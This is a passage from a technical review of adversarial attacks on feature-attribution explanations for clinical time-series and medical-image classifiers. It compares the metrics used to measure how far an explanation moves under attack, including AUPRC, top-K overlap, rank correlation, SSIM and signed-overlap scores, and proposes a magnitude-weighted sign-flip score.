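The experiments used six datasets. Three are synthetic, with a planted stretch of signal that determines the class, so the correct explanation is known. In one of these, LowVar, the stretch is a quiet period in one of two channels, and the class depends on which channel it is in and on its average level. The other three contain electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of brain activity in epilepsy, and movement data from wearable sensors. The explanation methods were integrated gradients and two specialised methods, TimeX and TimeX++, which train a separate network to mark the parts of a series that matter.

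The attacker knew the inner workings of the classifier and the explanation method, and could shift each value in a series by up to a tenth of the series' range. For a series that runs from 60 to 160, that is 10 units in either direction. The attacker had to make the classifier assign a specific wrong label, chosen at random in most of the datasets. The success rate is the share of series that received the target label, counting only those the classifier had originally labeled correctly.

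Wang and colleagues score the explanation by comparing it with a reference that marks each cell as important or not. For the synthetic data, the reference is the planted stretch. For abnormal heartbeats, it is the QRS complex, the sharp spike that cardiologists would examine. Where no such knowledge exists, the reference is the top 10 percent of the clean explanation.

The scores are computed by varying a threshold τ from 0 to 1 and selecting every cell whose attribution is at least τ. Precision is the share of selected cells that are marked in the reference, and recall is the share of marked cells that are selected.

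- AUP is the area under precision as τ varies: ∫₀¹ P(τ) dτ.
- AUR is the area under recall as τ varies: ∫₀¹ R(τ) dτ.
- AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall.

For the worked patient, the reference marks the three cells with the largest absolute values in the clean grid, which are the three variables at hour 4. When the cells in the attacked grid are ranked by absolute value, lactate at hour 3 comes first and is a miss. Heart rate and systolic pressure at hour 4 come next, and both are hits. Heart rate at hour 3 is fourth, a miss, and lactate at hour 4 is fifth, the last hit. Precision at the three hits is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5. Averaging these, a common way to calculate AUPRC, gives 0.59.

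| Explanation | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Attacked | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

AUP here counts precision as zero above 0.8, where no cell qualifies. AUR is the average attribution in the marked cells, which is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 3 for the attacked grid. The clean explanation scores only 0.57, while a method that gave every cell the maximum value would score a perfect 1. AUPRC depends only on the order of the cells, so rescaling the attributions doesn't affect it. But a random order scores roughly the share of cells that the reference marks, so an AUPRC of 0.6 may be a better result on one dataset than on another.

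For the attacker in the worked example, who wants to change the explanation, a low score is a success. Wang and colleagues' attacker wants a high one. These are their results for TimeX++:

| Attack | LowVar success rate | LowVar AUPRC | ECG success rate | ECG AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.014 | 0.786 | 0.093 | 0.636 |
| Ordinary attack (PGD) | 0.846 | 0.258 | 0.946 | 0.639 |
| Earlier joint attack (ADV²) | 0.795 | 0.617 | 0.935 | 0.705 |
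| New joint attack (TSEF) | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.951 | 0.713 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is designed only to make the model predict the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues' ADV², adapted to time series, and Wang and colleagues' TSEF target the label and the explanation together.

On LowVar, the success rates of PGD and TSEF differ by 0.002, much less than the margins of about 0.04 reported for each, so the rates alone don't distinguish the two attacks. Their effects on the explanations are different. PGD moves most of the attribution away from the planted stretch, which could alert somebody who checks the explanations, while TSEF leaves it concentrated there. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a success rate on predictions can leave out important differences between attacks.

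The AUPRC is just as misleading on its own. Random noise hardly ever changes the prediction, yet its AUPRC on LowVar is 0.786, well above that of ADV².

The ECG results are much less dramatic. PGD changes about 95 percent of the labels as intended and random noise changes 9 percent, yet their AUPRCs are almost the same. By this measure, PGD damages the explanations about as little as noise does, even though it isn't designed to preserve them. Checking explanations against the QRS complex would be a poor way to catch even an ordinary attack on these tracings.

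TSEF's improvement over PGD, an ordinary attack, is modest here, at 0.074 compared with 0.587 on LowVar. It improves on ADV², the earlier joint attack, by only 0.008. The paper gives a margin of 0.001 for each of these scores, so the 0.008 difference is probably not chance, but it seems unlikely that a cardiologist could see it.

Two averages also can't show how often both parts of the attack worked on the same patient. If 85 percent of cases get the wrong label and 80 percent keep an acceptable explanation, the share with both could be anywhere from 65 to 80 percent. When one part mostly fails, the other part's average can be much higher than the joint share. In the epilepsy data, where the attacker tries to make the model miss a seizure, TSEF's AUPRC with TimeX is 0.981, the highest in the study's main results, but its success rate is only 0.190. At most 19 percent of these attacks produced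 both a missed seizure and a convincing explanation, and the high AUPRC may mostly reflect recordings that the model still classified correctly. A study of explanation-preserving attacks should therefore report the joint share directly.

Attackers can partly choose how to balance the success rate against the explanation scores. TSEF has a weight that sets how much the wrong label counts relative to the explanation. When Wang and colleagues increased this weight on two synthetic datasets, the success rate rose and the explanation scores fell. On the more complex dataset, increasing the weight a hundredfold lowered AUPRC by only about 0.01. A single pair of scores shows the balance at only one setting, so a comparison of two attacks is fairer if it reports several pairs for each.

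### When a single rate is enough

A success rate is easy to understand and compare, and it can be useful even though it depends on a chosen cut-off. Clinical trials often report the share of patients alive after three years, although survival time is continuous. The investigators choose the three-year cut-off before they have any results, and they usually publish the whole survival curve as well.

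In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the same analogy for attacks that try to get harmful output from AI systems. Three-year survival under one treatment can't fairly be compared with two-year survival under another. They argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. For attacks on explanations, that would mean using the same distance, cut-off, tolerance and budget on similar patients.

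The number of attempts has to match too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Someone who restarts a search from 90 random points and keeps the best explanation has a similar advantage over someone who runs it once.

A single success rate is most justified when the cut-off is part of the system under attack. If a hospital's monitoring software raises an alarm whenever the top-20 overlap with the clean explanation falls below 0.5, attack A sets off four alarms and attack B sets off two. The hospital uses this cut-off in practice, much like the line between "low risk" and "high risk", so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has good reason to care about it. The same applies when an attacker tries to hide a feature from a display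 that lists a fixed number of features.

Where no such rule exists, fixing the cut-off in advance is still worthwhile because it stops researchers from picking the value that makes their attack look best, but it doesn't make the value meaningful. Two teams could honestly report opposite results, with A beating B at a registered cut-off of 0.5 and B beating A at 0.4. Readers could reconcile the two reports only if the teams had also published the overlap for each patient.

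## Standard measures of how far an explanation has moved

The distances and similarities used to calculate these success rates come mostly from statistics and image processing. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists those in current use as the sum of absolute differences, Euclidean distance, top-K overlap, and the Kendall and Spearman rank correlations. Cosine similarity and structural similarity, an image measure, are also common.

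In the table, aᵢ is the attribution of cell i in the clean explanation and bᵢ is its attribution in the attacked one. C is the number of pairs of cells that the two explanations rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. The last two columns give the scores for the patient in the worked example.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Absolute values | Signed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
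| Top-K overlap (K = 3) | cells in both top-K lists ÷ K | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | – |
| Spearman correlation | covariance of the two sets of ranks ÷ product of their standard deviations | −1 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Kendall correlation | (C − D) ÷ (C + D) | −1 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Cosine similarity | Σaᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²) | −1 to 1 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² | 0 upwards | 0.87 | 1.65 |

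A higher score means more similar explanations on every measure except Euclidean distance. The attack looks fairly mild when the measures use absolute values, but with the signs kept, the cosine is −0.04, which means the two explanations are practically unrelated.

Much of the literature uses the absolute values of attributions, and dropping the signs can change whether an explanation method passes a test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, recount that integrated gradients failed a well-known test of explanation methods when the testers used absolute values, but passed when others kept the signs.

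### Overlap and rank correlation

The worked patient's top-3 lists before and after the attack share two cells, systolic pressure and heart rate at hour 4, so the overlap is 2/3. But those are the two cells that changed sign. Lactate counts as lost, even though it kept its sign and size and only moved by an hour. A signed overlap would not count the two reversals as agreement, but it would still count lactate as lost.

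The result also depends heavily on K. For this patient the overlap is 0 with K = 2, 0.67 with K = 3 and 1 with K = 5. Some papers define the measure as a count without dividing by K, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) does in its catalogue. This makes results for different K even harder to compare.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) object in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that, on images, top-K overlap treats a shift of one or two pixels as a complete loss. Random noise can then look as strong as a deliberate attack, and they propose giving credit for near misses. They also point out that overlap and rank correlation depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size.

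Rank correlation doesn't require a choice of K, but it gives unimportant cells the same weight as important ones. For the patient in the worked example, the same five cells are the largest in both explanations, and the attack didn't change the other seven. Spearman's correlation for those five cells alone is −0.70, because lactate at hour 4 fell from first place to last and lactate at hour 3 rose from last to first. Including the seven small, unchanged cells raises the correlation to 0.88.

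Unimportant cells can also lower the score. If an attack shuffles thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels but leaves the top of the list alone, the correlation falls although no viewer would notice. This may partly explain why, in Wang and Kong (2024), *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, integrated gradients kept a top-K overlap of 0.47 but a Kendall correlation of only 0.17 after an attack on an ordinarily trained model. Wang and Kong then averaged each explanation over random nearby inputs. This defence raised the overlap slightly, to 0.53, and more than doubled the Kendall correlation, to 0.38.

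*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets every negative Spearman correlation to 0, on the grounds that a negative value makes no sense for a difference in ranks and lowers the average. The −0.70 above would become 0, the same score as for two unrelated orders. This discards the most interesting result of an attack that reverses the order of the reasons.

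Top-k overlap and rank correlation may not match the change that people see. Ghorbani and colleagues compared an attack that lowers the attributions of the top pixels with one that moves the centre of the highlighted area. The two attacks had similar effects on top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation, but the second changed the look of the maps more. Of the three measures they tried, the distance the centre moved matched the perceived change best. Random noise had a large effect on the overlap but left the overall shape of the maps much as it was.

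### Distance and angle

Euclidean distance reflects changes in both the size and sign of attributions. For the worked patient, the four changes of 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 give √2.72, or 1.65. The same distance could come from one cell changing by 1.65 or from all twelve changing by 0.48, so it doesn't show where the change is. It also has no upper limit, and it would be different if the attributions were in percentage points of risk instead of log-odds. A distance of 1.65 is large here only because the clean explanation has a length of 1.10.

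Cosine similarity removes the units by dividing by the length of each explanation, so halving every attribution would still give a perfect score of 1. Wang and Kong regard this as an advantage because they want to compare the direction of attributions, not their magnitude. Ignoring magnitude matters little for SHAP and integrated gradients when an attack preserves the prediction, because their attributions must then add up to the same total and cannot all be halved. Plain gradients have no fixed total, so cosine similarity can miss a change in their magnitude.

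If a study first scales both explanations to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them equals 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, so reporting both measures adds no information beyond reporting one.

Gradient-based search can optimise cosine similarity directly, but not overlap or rank correlation, which change in jumps. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proves that a higher cosine implies a higher expected Kendall correlation, and uses cosine as a stand-in for it when training models to resist attacks. The result holds only on average, and the two measures can differ in a single case, as the worked patient's signed scores do (−0.04 and 0.29).

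None of these scores accounts for how much the attacker changed the record. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. Kiourti and colleagues average the Euclidean distance only over inputs for which the model's score for the predicted class stays within a fixed margin. Both additions are reasonable, but a false explanation misleads a clinician just as badly however many values the attacker changed.

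### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on picture quality, where engineers wanted a score closer to human judgement than a pixel-by-pixel difference. It compares small patches at the same position in two images A and B:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) ÷ [(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by nearly zero. The score for the whole image is usually the average over all patches.

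SSIM can be negative because it includes a covariance, although *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) gives its range as 0 to 1. For the patient in the worked example, the signed explanations have an SSIM of −0.17 if we treat the whole grid as one patch and set the constants to 0.

Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the two patches are uncorrelated, so an explanation made of random noise can get the lowest possible score. They prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for squared distance after rescaling. They were studying a test that scrambles a model's parameters, but the same mathematics applies to attacks. A study that ranks attacks by low SSIM may rank one that turns the explanation into random noise above one that clearly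 highlights the wrong organ, although a doctor is far more likely to believe the second.

SSIM can also overstate how similar two explanations are. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison of explanations from intact and scrambled networks because the outlines of the input image can survive in both explanations and keep the score misleadingly high.

### A study of medical images

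Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues used three measures side by side in *Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition* (*Machine Learning*, January 2026). They used three public datasets: 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, 5,856 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, and 109,309 retinal scans with four diagnoses. They trained four convolutional networks and four transformers on each dataset, and tested eight explanation methods on the convolutional networks and two on the transformers. They also tested ordinary image noise.

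For each method, they attacked 100 randomly chosen images of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, or two levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Over 100 steps, the attack lowered the average attribution of the pixels that ranked highest in the clean explanation. It kept the best version of the image that still had the original label.

Their two existing measures were SSIM and Euclidean distance. They added a third, which they call convolution density agreement, because they considered two maps similar if they highlight neighbouring pixels. It takes three steps:

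1. Smooth each map by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it.
2. Divide each smoothed map by its sum, so that its values add up to 1 like a probability distribution. Call the results P and Q.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence of P and Q and subtract it from 1.

The divergence measures how far each distribution is from their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

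Density agreement runs from 0, for distributions that don't overlap, to 1, for identical distributions. Suppose that each map highlights a single pixel. If the two pixels are next to each other in a row, six of the nine cells in their smoothed blocks coincide and the agreement is 0.67. It falls to 0.33 when they are two pixels apart and to 0 at three or more, so a highlight that moved three pixels gets the same score as one that moved to the other side of the image.

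These are the average scores for skin images with ResNet50, one of the convolutional networks, after the attack:

| Explanation method | Density agreement | SSIM | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Saliency | 0.75 | 0.29 | 17.3 |
| Input × gradient | 0.66 | 0.23 | 17.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.28 | 16.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 11.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 |
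| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.53 | 50.2 |
| FinerCAM | 0.53 | 0.47 | 54.3 |

Plain saliency uses the gradient at each pixel, while DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a baseline image. Saliency looks more robust than DeepLIFT on density agreement (0.75 against 0.62) but less robust on SSIM (0.29 against 0.47). With 100 images per method, both gaps are too large to be chance. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and convolutional network, DeepLIFT does better on SSIM and Euclidean distance every time, while saliency does better on density agreement in eight.

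Grad-CAM++'s rank varies even more with the measure used. On skin images with ConvNeXt, another of the networks, it ranks first of the eight methods on density agreement (0.77) but last on both SSIM (0.23) and Euclidean distance (88.5). The Grad-CAM methods tend to highlight broad regions instead of scattered pixels, which probably inflates a distance summed over every pixel.

Repetto and colleagues call SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the most robust technique across all metrics. It ranks first or ties for first in eleven of the twelve combinations on SSIM and on Euclidean distance, but ranks first in only six on density agreement. The measures sometimes agree more closely. On the transformers, AttnLRP beats LibraGrad in all twelve combinations on SSIM and Euclidean distance, and in eleven on density agreement.

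They interpret saliency's good density agreement, 0.75, as a sign that the overall structure of its maps survives the attack. The score may also be high because gradients often resemble noise, as Binder and colleagues note, and smoothing makes fine speckle look uniform. Two checkerboard maps with no highlighted pixels in common would have a density agreement of 0.99. Scoring the saliency maps of unrelated images against each other would show how much of the 0.75 comes from the attack leaving the structure intact.

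The attack targeted the top pixels rather than any of the three scores. An attack designed to lower SSIM might produce a different ranking of the methods.

### Which measures work for tables and time series

Top-K overlap, rank correlation, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity require only that each cell in one explanation has a counterpart in the other, so they work for a table of patient features or a grid of variables by hours. *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of explanation methods for time series, compares explanations using Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and the overlap between the top 10 percent of points. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of two explanations after subtracting each one's mean.

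Top-5 overlap needs careful interpretation when a dataset has few features. Two of the four tabular datasets that Mikriukov and colleagues use have only seven. Any two top-5 lists drawn from seven features share at least three, so the overlap can't fall below 0.6, no matter how thorough the attack is.

SSIM and density agreement assume that neighbouring cells are related. This is true of pixels and consecutive hours, but the order of variables in a chart is arbitrary. Moving heart rate up a row in both explanations could change either score without changing the explanations themselves. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore use rank correlations for tables and keep SSIM for images. Repetto and colleagues suggest that SSIM and Euclidean distance may be more appropriate for tabular data than density agreement. This seems right for Euclidean distance, but SSIM's patches depend on position just as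 density agreement's 3 × 3 blocks do.

For the worked patient, smoothing almost hides an attack that changed the clinical meaning of the explanation. If we keep only the positive attributions, as the imaging study did, the density agreement between the clean and attacked explanations is 0.63 without smoothing and 0.99 with 3 × 3 smoothing that counts cells beyond the edge as 0. The agreement rises because each block covers up to 9 of the patient's 12 cells and averages lactate, blood pressure and heart rate together, whereas in an image of 224 by 224 pixels it covers only 9 of 50,176. Smoothing each variable separately across the hours would avoid the mixing.

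The simpler measures have the opposite weakness on a time series. Shuffling the hours the same way in both explanations would not change the scores, so lactate moving from hour 4 to hour 3 counts no less than lactate moving from hour 4 to hour 1.

### Keeping only positive attributions

Repetto and colleagues removed every negative attribution before scoring, so the maps show only pixels that support the prediction. They did this to make the explanations more intuitive. Density agreement also requires this step or a similar one, because a probability distribution can't contain negative values.

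In the worked patient, systolic pressure at hour 4 goes from −0.5 to +0.5. This reversal has no effect on measures that compare absolute values cell by cell. If only positive values are kept, it looks like a new reason for concern, while the change in heart rate at hour 4, from +0.4 to −0.6, looks like a reason that disappeared. Scores computed this way detect a change in both cells but do not show that each cell now supports the opposite conclusion.

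Other changes don't affect the scores at all. Suppose an attacker takes the clean explanation and moves the −0.5 for systolic pressure from hour 4 to hour 1. The total is still 1.3, so the prediction can stay the same, and the positive attributions are identical. Density agreement and SSIM would both be a perfect 1, and the Euclidean distance would be 0, compared with 0.71 when calculated from the signed attributions. Yet the explanation would no longer show anything reassuring in the patient's current readings. An attack on a chest X-ray could likewise erase the regions that count against pneumonia, and the study's three scores would still indicate a perfectly stable explanation as long as the regions that count for it stayed the same.

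## Scoring changes of sign

A clinician can learn as much from a measurement that lowers a patient's predicted risk as from one that raises it. Razmi and colleagues argue, for example, that a medication that makes a disease less likely to develop matters no less to a clinician than the factors that point towards the disease.

In low-risk patients, negative attributions can make up most of the explanation. *Artificial intelligence forecasting mortality at an intensive care unit* shows the SHAP attributions for a survivor whose predicted chance of leaving intensive care alive was 99.99 percent. Most are negative, with systolic pressure and heart rate among the strongest. The largest positive attribution is for pulse pressure, the gap between the systolic and diastolic readings, so systolic pressure and pulse pressure have opposite signs even though they are closely related. If an attacker reversed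 both signs, the display would list the same measurements, but a clinician would worry about systolic pressure instead of pulse pressure.

The sign of an attribution is also easy to overinterpret. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* describes a negative SHAP value as a "protective or lowering effect", although an attribution doesn't identify a cause. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, nobody can conclude that SHAP or integrated gradients helps people do better than random guessing when they decide how to change an input to get a different prediction. A score for sign changes therefore measures how much of the displayed explanation has reversed, which may differ from how much the attack harms treatment.

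### Signed overlap and sign agreement

To calculate signed top-K overlap, Razmi and colleagues take the K largest attributions by absolute size from the clean and attacked explanations. Among the cells c that appear in both lists, they count those for which

Φ(X̃)_c × Φ(X)_c > 0

The product of the two attributions is positive only if they have the same sign. The paper's formula gives a count, and dividing that count by K gives a share between 0 and 1.

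In the worked example, the patient's unsigned top-3 overlap of 2/3 comes from systolic pressure and heart rate at hour 4. Their products are −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 and 0.4 × −0.6 = −0.24. Both products are negative, so the signed overlap is 0.

An attack that replaced all three cells with others would also have a signed overlap of 0, without reversing any signs. A study should therefore report the unsigned overlap as well. The difference between the two, 0.67 here, is the share of the top K that stayed on the list but changed sign.

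Razmi and colleagues also adapt the measure to targeted attacks. They divide the attacked explanation's signed overlap with the reference explanation by its signed overlap with the clean one, so a ratio above 1 means that the attacked explanation is closer to the reference than to the clean one. The ratio is undefined when an attack has removed all agreement with the clean explanation, because the denominator is then 0, as it is for the worked patient with K = 3. Researchers who use the ratio therefore have to state how they handle such cases.

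Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, arrived at nearly the same measure while studying a different problem, how much explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies about what counts as a disagreement. Twenty-one called the top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. The sign mattered to 19 and the order of the top features to 18. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that gave bankruptcy opposite signs, and would trust the prediction only with the explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal.

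No clinicians took part, and the questions weren't about attacks, so the interviews are only indirect evidence of what a doctor would notice. They do show that people who work with these explanations every day attend to signs.

Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into several measures, four of which use the top K features. Feature agreement, the unsigned top-K overlap, counts every shared feature. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both lists, rank agreement only if it has the same position, and signed rank agreement only if it has the same sign and position. All four divide the count by K.

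| Measure for the worked patient | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (unsigned overlap) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sign agreement (signed overlap) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.2 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.2 |

With K = 5, the unsigned overlap is perfect even though two of the five attributions have changed sign. Only heart rate at hour 3 keeps both its sign and its position.

Signed rank agreement is very strict. If an attacker adds one new cell at the top of the list and leaves the rest alone, every other cell moves down a place and the score falls from 1 to 0, although K − 1 of the original K cells are still there with the right signs. Sign agreement is more informative for most purposes, and rank agreement is worth reporting alongside it if the display is a ranked list.

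The two definitions of signed overlap treat attributions of exactly 0 differently. Krishna and colleagues count two zeros as agreement because they have the same sign, but Razmi and colleagues do not, because the product of two zeros is not positive. With K = 12, the worked patient's clean explanation would score 1 against itself by Krishna's rule and 0.75 by Razmi's, because three of its top 12 attributions are 0. This could matter for patients with many missing values, who may have fewer than K nonzero attributions.

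Rank correlation can miss changes of sign if it ranks attributions by absolute size. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 on this ranking but a Pearson correlation of −0.83 on the signed values.

### Why the changes must add up to zero

The worked patient's attacker had to offset every increase with an equal decrease. This follows from the rule that the attributions add up to the output minus a base value, as long as the base value stays fixed. Write φᵢ for the clean attributions, φ̃ᵢ for the attacked ones, x̃ for the altered record and φ₀ for the base value:

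Σφᵢ = f(x) − φ₀

Σφ̃ᵢ = f(x̃) − φ₀

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the base value:

Σ(φ̃ᵢ − φᵢ) = f(x̃) − f(x)

The changes in the attributions add up to the change in the output, so they add up to zero if the output stays the same. For the patient in the worked example, the four changes are −0.6, +0.6, +1.0 and −1.0, which add up to zero.

The worked patient's attributions must still total 1.3 after an attack. The positive ones must therefore add up to at least 1.3, so the attacker can't remove every indication of danger. The attacker also can't reverse the sign of every attribution in the clean explanation, because the total would then be −1.3.

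The offset that the constraint requires may still go unnoticed. Razmi and colleagues' records have 912 cells, so an attacker who raised one attribution by 1.0 could offset it by lowering each of the other 911 by about 0.001. A clinician who saw only the top five attributions would see the reversal but none of the small decreases.

An exact balance is also no evidence of an attack. The usual SHAP software estimates attributions from a sample of feature combinations. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) explains that the software forces these estimates to add up to the correct total. Random differences between two runs on the same record with the same comparison data therefore also add up to zero. The sum of the changes is more useful as a check on the experiment. If it differs from the change in the output, the base value has moved or there is an error in the calculation.

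*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) uses the same additive property in the other direction. It uses how quickly the attributions for two classes change near a record to derive a condition under which the predicted class can't switch from one to the other. The proof assumes that attributions change linearly within the perturbation budget, which may not hold for a large change to one reading.

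The zero-sum constraint fails in several common situations:

- **The attack preserves only the class.** Raising the worked patient's risk to 49 percent, just under a 50 percent cut-off, gives the attacker 0.86 in log-odds to spend. That is enough to turn systolic pressure at hour 4 from −0.5 to +0.36 and change nothing else. If the score must still round to 29 percent, the changes have to add up to between about −0.02 and +0.03, far too little to pay for a reversal of this size.
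- **The base value moves.** This can happen if the attacker alters the model or the data that SHAP uses for comparison. The changes then add up to the change in the output minus the change in the base value.
- **The method is not additive.** Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT among the methods whose attributions add up to the output minus a baseline, but plain gradients have no such total.
- **The model has a separate score for each class.** The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so both can rise by 1.0 without changing it. The attributions for either score then rise by 1.0 in total.

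The last case is relevant to RETAIN, the attention-based network that Razmi and colleagues attack. The contribution of variable k at time i is

ω_{i,k} = α_i W(β_i ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) x_{i,k}

Here x is the reading, α_i is the attention weight for that time, β_i is a vector of further weights, W and W_emb are matrices that the network learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The contributions to a class add up to its score minus a constant. Attention weights are never negative, and neither are the readings, which Razmi and colleagues scaled from 0 to 1, so the sign of a contribution comes from the factor between them in the formula. An attacker can reverse that sign only by altering the record so that the network computes a different β_i.

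Combining cells for display can also break the constraint. In *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, Chen, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) fed their model 200 derived features for each vital sign and a single value for each fixed characteristic, such as height. To get one attribution per vital sign, they summed the attributions of its 200 features instead of averaging them, which preserved the total. If they had averaged them, the displayed changes might not have balanced even when the underlying ones did.

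### How the sign depends on the comparison

For a logistic regression with independent inputs, Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, give a simple formula for the attribution in log-odds:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the model's coefficient, xᵢ is the patient's value and μᵢ is the comparison group's average. The same patient's heart rate of 95 can have a positive or negative attribution, depending on the comparison group. If each extra heartbeat per minute adds 0.02 to the log-odds of death, the attribution is 0.02 × (95 − 70) = +0.5 compared with healthy adults who average 70, and 0.02 × (95 − 110) = −0.3 compared with a ward that averages 110.

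*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) shows the effect in a model that predicts death within 15 years. When the baseline was the general population, age and sex were prominent in the explanation for a 74-year-old man. When the baseline was other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more. Across many older men, the attributions for age were centred on zero in the second comparison. For some of these men, age would presumably raise the predicted risk in one comparison and lower it in the other.

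Neither comparison is wrong. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend grouping patients by characteristics they can't change, such as age and sex. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* goes further and compares each person with healthy people of about the same age. This probably makes the signs easier to interpret, but an attacker who altered someone's recorded age would also change the comparison group, which could move the base value.

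An attacker who controls the baseline may be able to reverse the sign of an attribution without changing the record or the model. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so its output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each input. With (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Extending their example to a baseline of (2, 0) gives attributions of −½ and 1½. The model's output is 0 at all three baselines, so the attributions add up to 1 each time, and checking the total would not reveal the change of baseline.

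The sign of an attribution can also depend on the scale. Kumar and Chandran show that the same feature can have a positive attribution for the log-odds and a negative one for the probability. For example, a model could have an intercept of −1 and two independent, normally distributed inputs with means of 0, coefficients of 1, and standard deviations of 2 and 1. For a patient with values of 0.1 and 0, the first input's attribution is +0.1 in log-odds but, by Kumar and Chandran's approximation, about −5 percentage points in probability.

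This happens because a few patients with very high values account for much of the average risk in this population. Learning that a patient's value is close to average rules out those extremes, which lowers the expected probability even though the value is slightly above the mean. A software update that switched a display from log-odds to percentages could therefore reverse some signs without any attack.

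Before counting reversals, researchers should confirm that both explanations use the same comparison data and the same scale. Signs can also differ without an attack, for instance between retrained copies of a model.

### Weighting reversals by their size

Sign agreement treats a change from +0.01 to −0.01 the same as one from +0.5 to −0.5 if both cells are in the top K. Near zero, the sign may be meaningless. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes an intensive-care system with 86 inputs, one of which always equals 1 because of a faulty formula, and warns readers to ignore any SHAP value for that input. If that SHAP value went from slightly positive to slightly negative, sign agreement could count it as a reversal.

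Using the size of the attributions would help, but 24 of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. LIME's coefficients and SHAP's attributions are different quantities. This objection is weaker for an attack, because the same method produces both explanations.

The following magnitude-weighted sign-flip score is a new construction, not an established measure. With aᵢ for the clean attribution of a cell and bᵢ for the attacked one,

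F = 2 × Σ min(|aᵢ|, |bᵢ|) ÷ Σ(|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|)

The numerator sums only the cells whose sign has reversed, and the denominator sums all cells. F is 0 if no sign has reversed and 1 if the attacked explanation is the clean one with every sign reversed. Because the numerator uses the smaller of the two sizes, a cell counts heavily only if its attribution was large both before and after the attack. A change from +0.5 to −0.01, which is closer to a disappearance than a reversal, adds only 0.02 to the numerator. The score also doesn't jump when an attribution crosses zero.

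For the worked patient:

1. Systolic pressure at hour 4 went from −0.5 to +0.5, so the smaller size is 0.5.
2. Heart rate at hour 4 went from +0.4 to −0.6, so the smaller size is 0.4.
3. The absolute values add up to 2.5 in the clean grid and 2.7 in the attacked grid.
4. F = 2 × (0.5 + 0.4) ÷ (2.5 + 2.7) = 1.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.35.

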